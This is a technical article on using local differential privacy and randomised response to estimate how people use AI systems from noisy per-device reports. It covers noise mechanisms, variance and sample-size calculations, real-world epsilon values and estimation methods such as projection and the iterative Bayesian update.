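# Estimating AI usage and training data distributions from locally privatised reports

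## What a privatised report is and what can be learned from it

Local differential privacy is a way of collecting statistics about a group of people without collecting their true records. Each person's device randomly alters its data before sending it, so the collector receives only the altered value, called a privatised report. A single report may not match the true data, but the rule for altering the data is public, so an analyst with many reports can estimate how much of the pattern in them comes from the random changes and correct for it. The idea began in survey research in the 1960s, and technology companies now use it to gather usage data from phones and browsers.

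Privatised reports might let a developer or an auditor learn what people ask an AI system for without holding the requests. The usual way to find out is to keep the conversations and have a language model sort or summarise them. *Urania* (2025), which proposes a differentially private alternative, reviews several such analyses and notes that none came with a formal privacy guarantee.

### Who is protected from whom

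Local noise does not hide a prompt from whoever runs the model, because a chatbot cannot debug a program from a randomly chosen category label. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a 2024 account of the servers that handle Apple's heavier AI requests, explains that data-centre hardware needs the unencrypted request in order to answer it. Apple therefore processes requests on locked-down machines that delete them after responding and run software that outside researchers can inspect. In 2026 Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* extended the scheme to Google Cloud. The scheme uses hardware and encryption, not noise, to reduce the number of people who could see a prompt.

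Noise is useful when the person who wants the statistics doesn't hold the true data. The clearest case is data on a user's own device. In April 2025, Apple described such a system for Genmoji, a feature that draws custom emoji from a typed prompt. Apple polls the devices of users who have opted in to find out whether a particular prompt fragment has appeared on them, and each device sends back either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it.

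An organisation can also randomise its users' records before sharing them. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers could send the developer one randomised category per user and keep the text to itself. Or a chatbot provider could randomise each record in its logs before passing them to an outside auditor. The provider would still hold the true records, so the noise would protect users only from the auditor and from anyone who later obtains the auditor's files. *Locally Differentially-Private Randomized Response for Discrete Distribution Learning* (Pastore and Gastpar, 2018) analyses this arrangement. A curator sees the true records and passes each one separately through the same noisy process. One observer then tries to infer the overall distribution, and another tries to infer a single person's record. In practice both observers may be the same auditor. A provider that already holds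 all the data could instead add noise only to the final totals, which is central differential privacy and usually loses much less accuracy. The case for local noise is strongest where users do not want to trust any collector with the true values.

### The guarantee

Write M for the random rule that turns a true value x into a report y. The rule satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every report y and every pair of possible true values x and x′,

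$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y].$$

Any given report is at most e^ε times as likely under one true value as under any other. At ε = 0 the report does not depend on the true value. At ε = 1 the limit is a factor of about 2.72, and at ε = 5 it is about 148, which is not much protection. The same factor limits how much a report can change an observer's odds between two values. If an observer thought it twice as likely that someone had asked about coding as about health, a report at ε = 1 can raise or lower those odds by a factor of at most 2.72, even after further computation on the report.

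The privacy guarantee limits what a person's own report reveals, but others can still draw conclusions about that person from the published statistics. If the results show that nearly everyone at a law firm uses the assistant for drafting, a colleague can guess that a particular lawyer does too, whether or not that lawyer took part.

A value of ε means little unless we know what it protects. The US standards agency NIST (2023), in draft guidance that a final version replaced in 2025, treats the guarantee as the combination of ε and the privacy unit, which might be one request, one upload or everything a user sends in a month. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), an analysis of AI image generation, releases its statistics with a total ε of at most 0.04 per conversation, which protects a single conversation very strongly. For a user with 50 conversations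 in the data, the bounds add up to ε = 2 in the worst case, so the odds about that user's whole history could shift by a factor of about 7. The bounds add up in the same way for a phone that sends a fresh report every day.

### Warner's survey method

The simplest rule of this kind is four decades older than the term "differential privacy". Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) addresses the problem that people lie or refuse to answer when interviewers ask sensitive questions. Each interviewee gets a spinner that points to "Group A" with probability p and to "Group B" otherwise. The interviewee spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group. A "yes" could therefore come from a member of either group.

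A version with coins is easier to follow. Toss a coin. If it lands tails, answer truthfully. If it lands heads, toss again, and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Someone with the sensitive trait then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. (A spinner with p = 0.75 gives exactly the same probabilities.)

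Suppose 1,000 people follow the coin rule and 350 say "yes". The rule would produce about 250 yeses if nobody had the trait and about 750 if everybody did. The observed 350 is a fifth of the way from 250 to 750, so an estimated 20% of the people have the trait, though the interviewer cannot tell which ones.

Randomising the answers means that a larger sample is needed for the same precision. In Warner's own example, with p = 0.75 and a population split evenly, it takes about 400 interviews to match the precision of 100 direct answers, assuming the direct answers are honest. Warner's concern was that they may not be. In one of his comparisons, 60% of the population belongs to Group A, and a tenth of the minority falsely claims to belong to it as well. A direct survey is then off by four percentage points however many people it reaches. With 1,000 interviews, the randomised survey has 3.41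 times the mean squared error of the direct one when p = 0.6, but only 0.21 times when p = 0.9. These figures assume that people answer honestly when they use the spinner, which Warner left as an empirical question. This is mostly not a concern with software, because the program does the randomising, though users still decide whether to switch reporting on.

Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage (2016) proved in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* that Warner's method, randomised response, gives the smallest possible worst-case error for a yes-or-no question at every ε. Researchers are still finding uses for it. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026), for example, uses it to move the watermarking of AI text from individual detection to aggregate estimation.

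### More than two categories

Requests to an AI system need more than two labels. Warner suggested handling five income classes with five separate yes-or-no answers per person. K-category randomised response uses a single answer instead. The device reports the true category with probability p and each of the other K − 1 categories with probability q. These probabilities must add up to one, so p + (K − 1)q = 1, and using the full privacy allowance means setting p = e^ε q. Solving the two equations gives

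$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1},\qquad q=\frac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}.$$

*Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response* (Pinzón, ElSalamouny and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent description that makes the arithmetic easier. The device sends the true category with probability p − q, and otherwise sends one picked uniformly from all K categories, including the true one.

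Suppose 100,000 users of an AI assistant each send one report at ε = 1. Software on each user's device sorts one of their requests into one of five categories and then randomises the label. The true shares in the table are invented for this running example. With K = 5, p is 0.405 and q is 0.149.

| Category | True share | Expected reports | Chance that the label on a report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
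| Coding | 25% | 21,279 | 47.5% |
| Writing | 35% | 23,836 | 59.4% |
| Information | 28% | 22,046 | 51.4% |
| Health | 2% | 15,396 | 5.3% |
| Other | 10% | 17,442 | 23.2% |

(Rounding makes the reports add up to 99,999.) About 74,400 of the 100,000 devices pick a category uniformly at random, which puts roughly 14,885 reports in every category regardless of what anyone asked. The other 25,600 or so report their true category, and a quarter of those, about 6,394, are coding, which brings the coding total to 21,279. In general, if θ is a category's true share, its expected share of the reports is q + (p − q)θ. The noise greatly shrinks the differences between categories. Writing is really 17.5 times as common as health, but it gets only about 1.5 times as many reports.

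### One report and a hundred thousand

The health row shows how little a single report reveals. Of the 15,396 people expected to send "health", only about 809 asked a health question. An observer who knew beforehand that 2% of users ask about health, and who then sees "health" beside someone's name, should raise the chance that this person asked about health to 5.3%. The odds rise from 1:49 to about 1:18, which is the full factor of 2.72 that the guarantee allows. The chance for writing is higher, at 59.4%, because the observer would have started at 35%.

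A channel matrix sets out these probabilities with a row for each true category and a column for each report. Each cell holds the probability of that report given that true category. For K-category randomised response, the diagonal cells all contain p and the rest contain q. The expected share of "health" reports is the sum of the cells in the health column, each multiplied by the true share for its row. Recovering the true shares means reversing this calculation, which is possible only if the rows differ enough for the matrix to have an inverse. At ε = 0 every row is the same, so there is no inverse and no number of reports will help, just as Warner could have learned nothing from a spinner with p = 1/2.

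Recovery can also be treated as a comparison between guesses. Suppose one analyst believes that 2% of users ask about health and another believes that 4% do. The likelihood of each guess is the probability of getting the observed reports if that guess were right. A single "health" report is about 1.03 times as likely under 4% as under 2%, so it barely helps to choose between them. With 100,000 reports, the expected number of health reports is about 15,908 under the 4% guess, roughly 500 more than under the 2% guess, while chance alone typically moves the count by a little over 100. A count of 15,396 would be around 19,000 times as likely under 2% as under 4%.

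Bayesian analysis adds a prior, which is how plausible the analyst found each set of shares before seeing any reports. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, which is how plausible each set of shares is given the reports. Here, even an analyst whose prior favoured 4% over 2% by ten to one would end up favouring 2% by about 1,900 to one. With only a few hundred reports, the prior would matter far more.

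### What recovery assumes

The calculations above rest on four assumptions.

- The list of categories is fixed in advance, and each report concerns exactly one of them. Someone must also decide which request a user's report describes. If the device picks one of its user's requests at random, heavy and light users count equally, and the result is an average over users. That can differ a lot from the share of all requests.
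- The reports are independent. Each device must draw its own noise without regard to any other device's. That is enough to describe the 100,000 people who reported. To say something about a wider population, the analyst also needs the people themselves to resemble independent draws from it, as Kairouz and colleagues suppose, and a single user who sends forty reports does not count as forty users.
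- The people who report resemble the people the analyst wants to describe. Apple's figures, for example, come only from users who opted in to sharing analytics, and no correction for noise can supply the requests of those who did not.
- The analyst knows the channel matrix. If a software version used a different ε from the one in the documentation, or a classifier mislabelled health questions as "information" before the noise went on, the correction would subtract the wrong amount. More reports would then make the wrong answer look more certain.

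## Choosing the categories, the noise and the number of reports

The running example assumed five categories, ε = 1 and 100,000 users. Whoever runs a real collection has to choose all three, and each choice limits the others. A longer list of categories or a smaller ε usually makes the estimated shares noisier, and only more reports can make up for that.

### What the device reports

In the simplest design, which the running example uses, the device sends one randomised label from a closed list of K categories. The collector can instead ask a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the request was about health. Or the device can send a string of bits, one for each category, with every bit randomised. The privacy guarantee for a bit string assumes that each true string contains exactly one 1. If a request can carry three labels, two users' strings can differ in six places instead of two,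 and a rule designed for ε then protects them only at 3ε.

None of these designs can take free text, because people phrase requests in so many ways that most prompts are unique. Under K-category randomised response, the chance of sending the true value falls sharply as the list grows. *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Wang, Blocki and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 65,536 possible values and an ε of about 3.9, where a device sends the true one only 0.075% of the time. Other rules avoid this drop, but their estimates are too noisy to detect rare prompts. A prompt that one user in 100,000 typed has a share of 0.001%, and at ε = 1 the typical error on any share estimated from 100,000 users is hundreds of times larger. Software on the device therefore has to sort requests into categories first. Apple's Genmoji polls avoid this only for prompt fragments that hundreds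 of people use.

A different technique adds noise to the prompt itself. *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) applies randomised response to every character of a prompt and relies on a remote language model to restore the common words from context. Each character has a privacy guarantee of ε, so a ten-letter word has a guarantee of 10ε. The scheme is designed to hide rare strings, such as names, from the company that answers the prompt, and it does not estimate how many people ask about anything.

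### Which rule adds the noise

K-category randomised response gets worse as the list grows, because every extra category takes some probability away from the true one. Researchers usually compare rules by the variance of an estimated share, which for an estimate that is right on average is the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth. Its square root, the standard error, is the typical size of the gap. For a category with a share near zero and N reports, Wang and colleagues give the variance of plain randomised response as

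$$\frac{K-2+e^{\varepsilon}}{N(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}.$$

They also propose two rules whose variance for such a category does not depend on K.

The first, optimised unary encoding, works on the string of bits. The device writes a 1 for the true category and a 0 for each of the others. It then keeps the 1 with probability 1/2 and turns each 0 into a 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is about 0.27 at ε = 1. The analyst counts the reports with a 1 in the health position and corrects for the false 1s. The method changes 0s less often than 1s because a long string has many 0s, and for a rare category nearly all the error comes from 0s that have turned into 1s. The basic version of RAPPOR, the system Google built for its Chrome browser, flips both kinds of bit with the same probability. By Wang and colleagues' formulas, its variance is 6% larger than that of optimised unary encoding at ε = 1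 and more than twice as large at ε = 4.

The second rule, local hashing, sends much less data when the list is long. The device randomly divides the K categories into about e^ε + 1 groups (four at ε = 1). It applies randomised response to the group that contains the true category, then sends the resulting noisy group and a code for the division it used. The collector counts the report towards every category in the reported group. Each device divides the list differently, so two categories that share a group on one device are usually in different groups on another, and the analyst can separate them over many reports.

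Both rules have the same variance for a category with a share near zero:

$$\frac{4e^{\varepsilon}}{N(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}.$$

*Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2021), which benchmarks the main methods, lists the same numerator for another scheme, Hadamard response. Plain randomised response has the smaller variance when K − 2 + e^ε is below 4e^ε, which is equivalent to K being below 3e^ε + 2. This threshold is about 10 categories at ε = 1, 24 at ε = 2 and 166 at ε = 4.

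This rule of thumb is slightly inaccurate because it ignores a part of the variance that grows with a category's share, and the shares on a short list are large enough for that to matter. Fang, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Further Study on Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy*, average the full variance over all categories and move the threshold to about 2.41e^ε + 2.56, or 9 categories at ε = 1. The rule also covers only the methods that Wang and colleagues compared. Pinzón and colleagues cite it as showing that plain randomised response is optimal among all locally private mechanisms below the threshold. That claim is too strong, because at ε = 1 subset selection does better with only six categories.

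In subset selection, the device sends a fixed-size set of categories. Each set that includes the true category is e^ε times as likely to be sent as each set that doesn't. The best size is about K/(e^ε + 1), rounded to a whole number. With ten categories and ε = 1, the device sends three, which include the true one about 54% of the time.

The table shows the typical error per category, in percentage points, for 100,000 reports at ε = 1. The figures come from Fang and colleagues' formulas and are averages over all the categories in the list.

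| Rule | 5 categories | 10 categories | 100 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain randomised response | 0.48 | 0.64 | 1.86 |
| Unary encoding or local hashing | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Subset selection | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

With five categories, the best set has only one member, so subset selection is identical to plain randomised response. Plain randomised response is then the obvious choice because it is the easiest to explain to users and to check. With ten categories, subset selection needs about 29% fewer reports than plain randomised response for the same precision. With 100 categories, plain randomised response is too imprecise to be useful, and even the best rule has a typical error of 0.60 percentage points when the average share is only 1%.

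Sending a set takes more bandwidth as the list grows, though the difference is negligible for a short list. Fang and colleagues propose Random Wheel Spinner, which matches the accuracy of subset selection with shorter messages. The device draws a random set independently of the user's request, then shifts the whole set along the list, favouring shifts that make it cover the true category. It sends only the seed that generated the set and the size of the shift.

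### Values of ε in use

Companies that use local noise have mostly chosen values well above 1. Ted, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, collects the published settings, including these:

| System | ε | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, time spent in Windows apps | 1.672 | One user for six hours |
| Apple, types of health data in use | 2 | One user for a day |
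| Apple, popular emoji | 4 | One user for a day |
| Google keyboard, new words | 10 | One word |
| Apple, new words | 16 | One user for a day |

The third column matters as much as the second. If the bounds add up, the Windows figure reaches about 6.7 over a day of four six-hour periods. A user of Google's keyboard can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days, so the worst-case ε for that person over that time is 600. Wang and colleagues calculated that Chrome's RAPPOR, which Google has since retired, had an ε of 4.39 or 7.78, depending on its settings.

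At ε = 16, the guarantee allows one report to shift an observer's odds by a factor of nearly nine million, so any real protection has to come from elsewhere. Ted notes that Apple also strips identifying details from reports and shuffles them, and lists a central guarantee of ε = 0.32 alongside the keyboard's local ε = 10. In *Locally Private Histograms in All Privacy Regimes*, Canonne and Gentle attribute the large values to the need for accuracy. Calculating the standard errors shows how strong that need is.

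### The error of an estimated share

In the running example each report says "health" with probability φ = q + (p − q)θ. If the users are independent draws from a wider population, the number of health reports follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Its variance is Nφ(1 − φ), so the variance of the reported proportion is φ(1 − φ)/N. The inversion estimate subtracts q from that proportion and divides the result by p − q. Subtracting a constant leaves the variance alone, while dividing by p − q divides the variance by (p − q)²:

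$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\varphi(1-\varphi)}{N(p-q)^2}.$$

Pinzón and colleagues print their version of the formula with p − q unsquared in the denominator, although the work they cite for it, by Wang and colleagues, has the square in the main term. In the example, p − q is 0.256, so omitting the square would make the standard error look half as large as it is.

For health, θ is 0.02 and φ is 0.154. With 100,000 reports, the variance is 0.0000199 and the standard error is 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points. The estimate would typically fall between 1.1% and 2.9%. The analyst could tell that health is a small category, but couldn't detect an increase from 2% to 2.5%.

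The 100,000 noisy reports give about the same precision as 980 noiseless answers. With N noiseless answers, the estimate's variance is θ(1 − θ)/N, which equals the noisy reports' variance of 0.0000199 when N = 980.

That number, the effective sample size, differs between categories. For writing, with a share of 35%, it is about 8,200. The absolute errors are similar (0.53 points for writing and 0.45 for health) because most of the error comes from the labels that devices pick at random, which are spread equally across the categories. A direct survey would have measured a small share with much less absolute error than a large one, so the random labels reduce the effective sample size more for the small share. Judged by the total squared error across all five shares, the reports are as accurate as about 6,000 direct answers.

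According to Kairouz and colleagues, the effective sample size falls from N to roughly Nε²/K for ε up to 1, if the collector uses the best available rule. The formula leaves out a constant factor (it gives 20,000 here), so it is only a guide to proportions. Halving ε cuts the effective sample size to a quarter, and doubling the number of categories halves it.

The variance above measures the error in estimates for the wider population from which the 100,000 users were sampled. An analyst who cares only about those users can leave out the sampling variance. *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy* (Pan, 2026) gives both formulas, which differ by exactly θ(1 − θ)/N. At ε = 1, leaving out this term only lowers the standard error for health from 0.446 to 0.444 points. At ε = 8, it lowers the standard error from 0.045 to 0.006 points, because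 there is little privacy noise and most of the error comes from sampling.

Asking fewer questions also helps. If the developer wants only the health share, every device can answer one yes-or-no question about it, and the standard error drops from 0.45 to 0.31 points. If the developer wants the other shares too, splitting the users into five groups of 20,000, with one question for each group, raises the error for health to 0.69 points, so the five-category report is better.

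Raising ε is far more effective. At ε = 4, the value Apple uses for emoji, the standard error for health in the five-category design falls to 0.064 points, and the 100,000 reports give the same precision as 48,000 direct answers. But 53% of the "health" reports are now true, compared with 5.3% at ε = 1, so anyone who sees "health" beside a name and believes it would be right more often than not.

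### A category of one in 10,000

Developers and auditors often care most about categories much smaller than health. Suppose one user in 10,000 asks an AI system for help with a particular kind of misuse, and every device answers a yes-or-no question about it at ε = 1, which gives p = 0.731 and q = 0.269. Among 100,000 users, about ten have asked for this help, and about seven of their devices report "yes". Nearly 26,900 devices whose users never asked for it also report "yes". The standard error of the estimated share is 0.30 percentage points, thirty times the true share.

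A modest target would be a standard error of half the share, or 0.005 points, which is just about enough to tell the share from zero. Putting that into the variance formula gives

$$N=\frac{0.269\times 0.731}{0.462^2\times 0.00005^2}\approx 370\text{ million}.$$

That is more people than live in the United States. Direct answers would reach the same precision with 40,000 people, of whom about four would be true cases. The reports needed fall quickly as ε rises, but each "yes" becomes more incriminating:

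| ε | Reports needed | Chance that a "yes" is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 370 million | 0.03% |
| 2 | 72 million | 0.07% |
| 4 | 7.6 million | 0.5% |
| 8 | 170,000 | 23% |

At ε = 8, a medium-sized service could collect enough reports. But a "yes" from a named user would then raise the chance that they had asked for this kind of help from one in 10,000 to nearly one in four, which is a serious thing to hold on file about somebody. Local noise seems a poor tool for counting rare misuse, because it requires either an enormous number of users or reports that come close to accusing individuals.

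### What no rule can beat

For a yes-or-no question, no other rule with the same ε could bring the 370 million down. Kairouz and colleagues proved that Warner's method is optimal using the fact that anyone who holds its reports can turn them into the reports that any other rule with the same ε would have produced, just by adding more randomness. The other rule's reports therefore cannot contain more information about the share.

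For longer lists, Pan derives an exact floor. It applies to the squared errors of all K shares added together, for estimates that are right on average, and it concerns the users who reported. When K is at least e^ε + 1, no rule can guarantee a total below

$$\frac{(K-1)\left[4Ke^{\varepsilon}-(e^{\varepsilon}+1)^2\right]}{NK(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}.$$

The new lower bound leaves almost no room for a better method, whereas an earlier one could, by Pan's account, be as low as 1/512 of the error that subset selection achieves. With five categories at ε = 1, plain randomised response is only about 4% above the new bound. Getting the typical error per category down to 0.1 points would take at least 2.2 million reports, whichever rule the devices used. For a very long list of categories, the bound per category approaches the variance of unary encoding and local hashing.

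An analyst may worry less about the total than about the single worst estimate, for instance when picking out the most common categories. Canonne and Gentle prove that for ε up to 1 the expected size of the largest error is at least proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{N\varepsilon^2}}.$$

For larger ε the bound is proportional to √(ln K/(Ne^ε)) or to ln K/(Nε), whichever is greater. These results don't supply the constants, so a designer can't use them to calculate how many reports to collect. They do show that when privacy is strong, a collector who halves ε needs about four times as many users to keep the same error guarantee for the worst category, whatever the encoding.

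Canonne and Gentle's proof covers collections in which each user sends a message without any back-and-forth. *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy* (2026) draws on a lower bound for estimating shares that holds even for fully interactive collections, so adapting later questions to earlier answers cannot remove the floor on error. A collector who needs more precision can still recruit more users, accept a larger ε, or use knowledge from outside the reports.

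## Turning noisy counts into estimated shares

We know without collecting any data that no category can have fewer than zero users and that the shares must add up to 100%. The simplest way of removing the noise does not enforce the first constraint, and the methods below differ mainly in how they enforce it.

### Inversion

Under K-category randomised response, a category with true share θ should receive a proportion q + (p − q)θ of the reports. From here on, let φ be the proportion it actually receives. Inversion treats the two as equal and solves for θ:

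$$\hat\theta=\frac{\varphi-q}{p-q}.$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many repetitions of the survey. Across those repetitions, the average of φ is q + (p − q)θ, and putting that into the formula gives θ.

Kairouz and colleagues express the same estimate as the reported proportions multiplied by the inverse of the channel matrix. With five categories and ε = 1, each report of a category adds 3.328 people to that category's estimated total and subtracts 0.582 from each of the others.

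Suppose only 2,000 people from the running example send reports, and 290 of the reports are "health". The estimated number of health users is 290 × 3.328 − 1,710 × 0.582, or about −30 people, which is −1.5% of the total. The table shows this estimate alongside three repairs.

| Category | Reports | Inversion | Zero and rescale | Projection | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 425 | 24.9% | 24.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
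| Writing | 480 | 35.6% | 35.1% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| Information | 445 | 28.8% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Health | 290 | −1.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 360 | 12.2% | 12.0% | 11.8% | 11.9% |

A survey that is working correctly can still produce a negative estimate. If 2% of users ask about health, the expected count is 308, and the actual count typically differs from that by about 16 through chance. Any count below 298 gives a negative estimate, which happens about a quarter of the time.

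With 100,000 reports, the estimate for a 2% category would almost never be negative. But a category that nobody uses gets a negative estimate about half the time, however large N is. All its reports come from the noise, so their number varies around Nq, and inversion gives a negative share whenever it falls below Nq. More reports only bring the negative estimates closer to zero.

Pinzón and colleagues note that this also holds for nearly empty categories. At ε = 1 with five categories, the estimate for a category that covers one user in 10,000 is negative 49% of the time with 100,000 reports, and still 41% of the time with ten million. In a long list of rarely used categories, nearly half the estimates will be negative.

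### Three repairs

The quickest repair sets negative shares to zero and divides the rest by their new total, which is 101.5% in the example.

Projection picks the valid set of shares closest to the inversion estimate in straight-line distance. It subtracts the same amount from every category and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the shares total 100%. Here coding, writing, information and "other" each lose 0.38 percentage points.

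Maximum likelihood picks the valid shares that make the observed counts most probable. In the example, this is equivalent to raising health's proportion of the reports from 14.5% to 14.9%, the proportion expected from noise alone, and shrinking the other proportions slightly so the total stays 100%. It then inverts the randomisation to get the estimated shares.

If inversion produces no negative shares, all three methods return its estimates unchanged. Even in the example, their estimates differ by at most 0.2 points, while the standard error for health is about 3 points. The choice of method matters much more on long lists.

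Some other repairs enforce only one of the two constraints. *Post-Processing in Local Differential Privacy* (2025), a benchmark of these methods, includes one that sets negative shares to zero without correcting the total. Another adds the same constant to every share to bring the total to 100%, but may leave some shares negative. This repair is useful for unary encoding, where the inverted shares need not add up to 100%.

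### Why valid estimates are biased

Any method that always returns valid shares is biased for some true distribution. Suppose nobody asks about health. The method can't return a negative share for health, so its average estimate will be above zero unless it returns exactly zero every time. But the noise can produce any set of counts whatever the true shares are, so a method that always returned zero in this case would also return zero when everybody asked about health. Pinzón and colleagues explain geometrically that moving the invalid estimates into the valid region, while leaving the others where they are, pulls the average inwards.

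If a survey of 2,000 people at ε = 1 included no health users and the other four categories were well above zero, all three repairs would give health an average share of about 1.2%. This bias falls to about 0.2% with 100,000 reports and approaches zero as the number of reports grows.

Averaging many small surveys does not remove the bias in the repaired estimates, though. If a collector surveyed 2,000 new people every week for a year, the average of the repaired estimates would still be about 1.2%, while the average of the raw inversion estimates would typically be within about 0.4 points of zero. The raw estimates are therefore worth keeping for later calculations, even if the published table shows repaired ones.

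### The iterative Bayesian update

To search all valid distributions for the maximum-likelihood shares, analysts usually use the iterative Bayesian update. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a general technique for models with latent variables. Here the latent variable is the true category behind each report. If the true categories were known, the analyst could count them to get the shares. Since they aren't, the analyst starts with a guess at the shares and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each true category is for each report. Averaging these probabilities over all reports gives new estimates of the shares, and the analyst then repeats the two calculations.

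The expectation step finds the probability that a report of category j came from someone in category i. If C is the channel matrix and θ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the current guess, this is

$$\gamma_{ij}=\frac{\theta_i^{(t)}C_{ij}}{\sum_k\theta_k^{(t)}C_{kj}}.$$

The maximisation step treats these probabilities as fractions of people and counts them, which gives the new guess:

$$\theta_i^{(t+1)}=\sum_j\varphi_j\,\gamma_{ij}.$$

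For the small survey, the first guess is 20% for every category. Under that guess, a "health" report has a 0.405 probability of coming from a health user, and any other report has a 0.149 probability. The expected number of health users is 290 × 0.405 + 1,710 × 0.149, or about 372, so the new guess for health is 18.6%. The same calculation gives 20.3% for coding, 21.0% for writing, 20.6% for information and 19.5% for "other". The next round starts from these five shares.

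No round lowers the likelihood, and the guesses approach a maximum-likelihood answer. The first guess must give every category a positive share, because each update multiplies the old share, so a share of zero stays at zero. Progress can be slow. The maximum-likelihood share for health is zero, but the first round only lowers the guess from 20% to 18.6%, and once the share is small, each round removes less than 1% of what is left.

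The method applies Bayes' rule to the category behind each report but produces a single best-fitting set of shares with no statement of uncertainty, so despite its name it is not a Bayesian analysis of the shares. A true health share of 3% would also fit these counts fairly well, so the 0% estimate is not a firm finding. Showing how plausible each value is requires a full posterior distribution over the shares.

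### An exact formula

For K-category randomised response, the analyst can skip the iteration. In their 2026 paper, Pinzón and colleagues prove that there is only one maximum-likelihood answer and give a formula for it, which they note agrees with one in the supplement to Kairouz and colleagues' 2016 paper. Let n be the number of categories with an estimated share of zero, and s the proportion of reports that name the remaining categories. Each remaining category has the share

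$$\hat\theta_i=\frac{\varphi_i}{\lambda}-\frac{q}{p-q},\qquad \lambda=\frac{(p-q)\,s}{1-nq}.$$

The difficulty is in knowing which categories should be zero. Pinzón and colleagues prove that a category with more reports never gets a smaller share than one with fewer, so the zeros must be the least-reported categories. That leads to a short algorithm:

1. Sort the categories from fewest to most reports, and start with n = 0 and s = 1.
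2. Take the next category in the list. If qs is greater than (1 − nq)φ, give it a share of zero, add 1 to n, subtract its φ from s, and repeat this step.
3. Otherwise stop, and use the formula for this category and all those after it.

In the small survey, the algorithm checks health first. Because qs (0.149) exceeds φ (0.145), health gets zero and s falls to 0.855. The algorithm checks "other" next and stops there, because qs (0.127) is less than (1 − q)φ (0.153). λ is then 0.2569, and the share for "other" is 0.18/0.2569 − 0.582, or 11.9%.

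The algorithm's slowest step is sorting, which is fast even for a long list. Pinzón and colleagues compared the algorithm with the iterative update on lists of 500 categories. With 10,000 reports, the update needed about 7,000 rounds to get close to the exact answer at ε = 1 and about 25,000 at ε = 0.5. With 500,000 reports, it needed about 20,000 rounds at ε = 1, and 40,000 were not enough at ε = 0.5.

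The update is still needed for rules that lack an exact formula, and the analyst must decide when to stop it. *On the Consistency and Performance of the Iterative Bayesian Update* (ElSalamouny and Palamidessi, 2025) stops when a round improves the log-likelihood by less than a chosen threshold. In one of its tests, with a different kind of noise, the update met the same threshold after 10 rounds from a good starting guess and after 296 from a poor one, so a fixed number of rounds is an unreliable stopping rule.

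### Which estimate is closest to the truth

Pinzón and colleagues also tested the accuracy of the three repairs in simulations. They varied ε from 1 to 10, the number of users from 100 to a million and the number of categories from 50 to 10,000, and ran each combination 100 times. They used three kinds of population: nearly uniform, moderately concentrated and highly concentrated. (For the last, their text and their captions give different settings, which would put either about 75% or about 96% of users in the top category.)

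Zero-and-rescale had the smallest mean squared error on nearly uniform data, and projection had the smallest on highly concentrated data. On moderately concentrated data, which method had the smallest error depended on ε and the number of users. The error of maximum likelihood was always between those of the other two. Pinzón and colleagues prove that it must be when one category falls below the level expected from noise and the rest are well above it, as in the small survey. The general pattern comes from experiments.

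A simple case shows why concentration matters. Suppose everyone belongs to the same one of 100 categories, and noise typically moves each estimate by one percentage point. About half of the 99 empty categories get positive estimates, with a combined share of about 40%. Rescaling divides everything by 1.4, which cuts the real category from 100% to about 71%. Projection subtracts about 1.7 points from every category, which removes most of the false shares and leaves the real category at about 98%. On nearly uniform data, the same subtraction does harm because it removes many categories that people really use.

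Real data gave similar results. One dataset recorded the first page that each visitor to a Hungarian news site clicked on, out of 41,270 pages. The clicks were highly concentrated, and projection did best. On two less concentrated US census datasets, on areas of residence and incomes, projection did better in some cases and rescaling in others. Maximum likelihood stayed close to the better of the two throughout. Pinzón and colleagues recommend it as the default when the shape of the data is unknown, which seems right. An analyst who has good reason to expect a few dominant categories would probably do better with projection.

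An earlier comparison makes maximum likelihood look stronger. Arcolezi, Cerna and Palamidessi (2023), in *On the Utility Gain of Iterative Bayesian Update*, tested the update on 14 privacy mechanisms against inversion followed by zero-and-rescale. For the seven designed for one-time collection, it reduced the mean squared error by 24% on average. There are three reasons to be careful with that figure:

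- The gain for plain randomised response was only 14%. It ranged from 39% on one synthetic distribution to zero on two others, including the uniform one.
- The study counted any loss as a gain of zero, so the averages are too favourable. The zero on uniform data may well hide a loss, since Pinzón and colleagues found that rescaling wins there.
- For mechanisms such as unary encoding, the study used a K-by-K table in place of the full channel matrix, which would need a column for every possible string of bits. Its results for those mechanisms are therefore not strictly tests of maximum likelihood.

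ElSalamouny and Palamidessi used the probabilities of whole bit strings. They found the update about as accurate as the standard estimator for basic RAPPOR on two synthetic datasets with ten categories. Arcolezi and colleagues reported an average gain of 28% for the same mechanism, though mostly on longer lists of categories.

### Long lists and small categories

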